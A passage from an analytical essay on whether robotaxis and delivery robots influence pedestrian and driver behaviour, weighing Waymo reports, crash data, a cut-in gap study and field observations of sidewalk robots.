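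These accounts show that the cars drive more assertively, but not that they are designed to influence people. At least three kinds of planner could make a car roll forward as a pedestrian finishes crossing, and they would all look the same from the pavement. A simple planner might follow a rule to go once the pedestrian is out of the car's lane. A more sophisticated one might predict how the pedestrian will react to a rolling car and go only if that looks safe. A planner designed for influence would start rolling *because* it predicts that the pedestrian will hurry up.

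*Waymo Robotaxis Often Fail to Stop for Pedestrians* (Ionescu, 2024) reports that *Washington Post* columnist Geoffrey Fowler recorded more than a dozen occasions when a Waymo didn't stop as he stepped into a marked crosswalk in San Francisco. According to Slashdot's *Should Waymo Robotaxis Always Stop For Pedestrians In Crosswalks?*, Waymo responded that its cars look for signs that a pedestrian intends to cross, such as forward movement, and may keep going if the cars beside them don't yield.

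So the cars estimate what people are about to do, but that falls short of predicting how a person's behaviour depends on the car's next move. This is the difference between P(h) and P(h | a) in the earlier example of the nudging robot. It matters in Fowler's test, in which Fowler took one step and then stopped to see whether the car would yield. A car that treats this pause as a lack of intent to cross overlooks the possibility that the pedestrian is waiting for the car. Waymo's planner may be able to account for this, but Waymo didn't say so in its reply.

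A vehicle can also be too timid in one situation and dangerous in another, so calling it assertive or cautious in general is too simple. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part II*, tested the open-source driving software Autoware in simulation. At a marked crosswalk, it waited several seconds after the pedestrian had crossed in 71% of cases. When a pedestrian crossed where there was no crosswalk, it hit them in 79% of cases.

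### What crash reports show

None of the accounts of Waymo's new driving style compares how other people behaved before and after the change. Crash reports can't fill this gap. Waymo reported 69 crashes in Los Angeles County in 2024 and 219 in 2025, according to the Los Angeles Times' *L.A. now has more driverless cars, involved in more crashes* (2026). It had reported another 186 in 2026 by early October, and the Waymo was stopped in 82 of those. But Waymo was also putting more cars on the road, so the increase doesn't show that assertive driving caused more crashes.

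Understanding AI's *Human drivers keep crashing into Waymos* reviews 78 crashes between August 2025 and March 2026 that caused an injury or set off an airbag. In 48 of them, another vehicle hit the Waymo from behind, including six in which the Waymo was yielding to someone. Almost all of the Waymos' mistakes came from excessive caution. This gives some support to Ludwick's argument that passive cars cause trouble and suggests Waymo hadn't eliminated the problem.

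Waymo estimates that, through the end of 2025, its cars had 82% fewer injury-causing crashes than human drivers in the same cities, and 92% fewer crashes that injured pedestrians. These figures are good evidence of the cars' overall safety, but they are less useful for judging the new driving style because they combine miles driven before and after the change.

Crash data also omit near misses, such as when a pedestrian jumps back onto the kerb in time. Maxwell (2026) reports in *As Waymo Works to Solve Problems, It Creates New Ones* that a CNN investigation found close calls with pedestrians and cyclists. To tell whether assertive driving made such incidents more common, we would need their rate per mile before and after the change.

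### People who take advantage of cautious vehicles

The most detailed evidence on whether drivers exploit robotaxis comes from Waymo's own recordings. Alhuraish, Wang and Zhou (2026), in *Cut-In Gap Acceptance Toward Autonomous vs. Human-Driven Vehicles*, used them to compare how closely human drivers cut in front of Waymos and in front of other people's cars:

| | In front of a Waymo | In front of a human driver |
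|---|---|---|
| Cut-ins | 706 | 3,172 |
| Median gap | 7.58 m | 9.57 m |
| Gap under 10 m | 68.0% | 51.8% |
| Gap under 5 m | 9.1% | 14.4% |
| Median speed of the car cutting in | 51.7 km/h | 37.7 km/h |

The typical gap was 2 metres shorter in front of a Waymo, though the two groups overlapped heavily. In a random pair of cut-ins, one from each group, the gap in front of the Waymo would be shorter about 57% of the time.

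Alhuraish and colleagues offer two explanations. Drivers may be exploiting a car that they know will yield, or they may have correctly learned that it brakes reliably and that a shorter gap is safe. As evidence of exploitation, the researchers cite the fact that drivers who cut in front of a Waymo were going faster relative to it. But a driver who is pulling away needs less room, and in 91.4% of these cases the car cutting in was moving at least as fast as the Waymo.

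The difference in gaps remained when the researchers compared only cases at speeds between 40 and 65 km/h. That rules out speed as the whole explanation, but the drivers cutting in may not have been pulling away equally fast. Waymos also leave more space ahead, which gives drivers more opportunities to cut in. And there were fewer gaps under 5 metres, whereas one might expect more if drivers were exploiting the cars ruthlessly.

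At intersections without signals, the pattern is weaker. *Automated Vehicles at Unsignalized Intersections* (2024) used post-encroachment time and time to collision to analyse recordings from Waymo and Lyft. Human drivers seemed to behave about as aggressively towards automated vehicles as towards each other.

People say they would treat automated vehicles differently. *Wait or cross?* (2026) cites a survey in which 493 people in Australia reported a stronger intention to cross in risky situations when the approaching vehicle was automated than when a human was driving. This is weaker evidence than a recording, because the respondents didn't actually cross a road. In interviews for *A User-driven Design Framework for Robotaxi* (2026), one passenger said that other drivers dare to cut in front of a robotaxi because it doesn't dare to compete for lanes.

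SFist's *What Happens When the Waymo You're Riding In Gets Attacked* (2026) describes people who stop robotaxis on purpose by getting so close that the cars won't move. In San Francisco, a man punched the windows of a Waymo for about six minutes while three passengers were inside. The car drove off once he had moved far enough away.

A different signal or a firmer merge wouldn't have solved this, because the man appears to have wanted a standoff, whereas in the game at the bollards both sides lose from one. Such incidents are therefore poor evidence about how ordinary pedestrians bargain over a gap, even though in both cases people know the vehicle will stop.

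### Delivery robots on pavements

Delivery robots come closer to the example of the bollards, but the public evidence on them is mostly descriptive. *Co-design Accessible Public Robots* (2024) summarises several field studies. On one university campus, delivery robots got in the way of pedestrians and created potentially unsafe conditions, especially for cyclists. Elsewhere, robots that got stuck blocked part of the pavement, and one blocked the ramp at the kerb, so that a wheelchair user couldn't get off the street and had no other route to be steered towards.

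Pedestrians usually adapt to robots and vehicles around them. *Walking with Robots* (2026) describes earlier observations of people noticing robots and moving out of their way, and of children discovering that they could play with a robot's sensors. In *Pedestrian-Vehicle Interaction in Shared Space* (2024), pedestrians constantly adjusted their speed, position and path in response to a vehicle among them. One man was startled to find the vehicle close behind him.

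It is hard to tell how much of people's behaviour is due to the robot. *Leveraging Sidewalk Robots for Walkability-Related Analyses* (2025) found that people walked steadily and directly on wide, uncrowded pavements but hesitated more on narrow, crowded ones. Pedestrians on a narrow street may therefore hesitate whether or not a delivery robot is there. A fair comparison would require observing the same street at similar times on days with and without the robot.

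Researchers can learn more about individual encounters by accompanying the robots, as *Hello, I'm Delivering. Let Me Pass By* (2026) proposes. However, a person beside the robot might make passers-by more polite. Also, a passer-by stepping aside is not enough to show influence in the sense used here.

### Comparing the field with the laboratory

The game models describe contested encounters, which are rare in ordinary traffic. Usually one party is clearly going to arrive first, so there is no conflict to settle. Soni and Fox had to create contests deliberately in their experiment with a self-driving pod. The experimenter started the pod closer to the crossing point after each crossing the pedestrian won, and further away after each one the pedestrian lost. Even then, only 10% of the recorded moments involved a conflict. The share of these contests that pedestrians won therefore can't be used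 to predict how often they would go first on a street.

Distances are also difficult to compare because the walking speeds differed. Pedestrians in that experiment began to yield at around 4 metres, and the average stopping distance on the Dutch campus was 3 metres. Soni and Fox had slowed their participants to about 0.4 metres per second, so 4 metres would take 10 seconds to walk, compared with about 2 seconds for 3 metres at a normal pace. The field data therefore don't confirm the model's timing, even though the distances are similar.

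The behavioural game models described earlier did better, but the encounters were between people. In *Behavioural models explaining and predicting transparent negotiations*, Markkula, He and colleagues (2023) point out that data on people meeting real automated vehicles are scarce, so they based much of their project's research on encounters between people and assumed that similar principles would apply to automated vehicles.

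Field recordings are even less useful for showing whether a robot's influence fades as people get used to it. Each clip in the Waymo dataset lasts 9.1 seconds and doesn't show whether a driver has encountered a Waymo before. The dataset dates from 2021, so it also can't show how drivers respond to the later, more assertive cars. A company could test whether the influence fades by introducing a new driving style in some neighbourhoods before others and comparing how often pedestrians stop, hurry or turn back in each.
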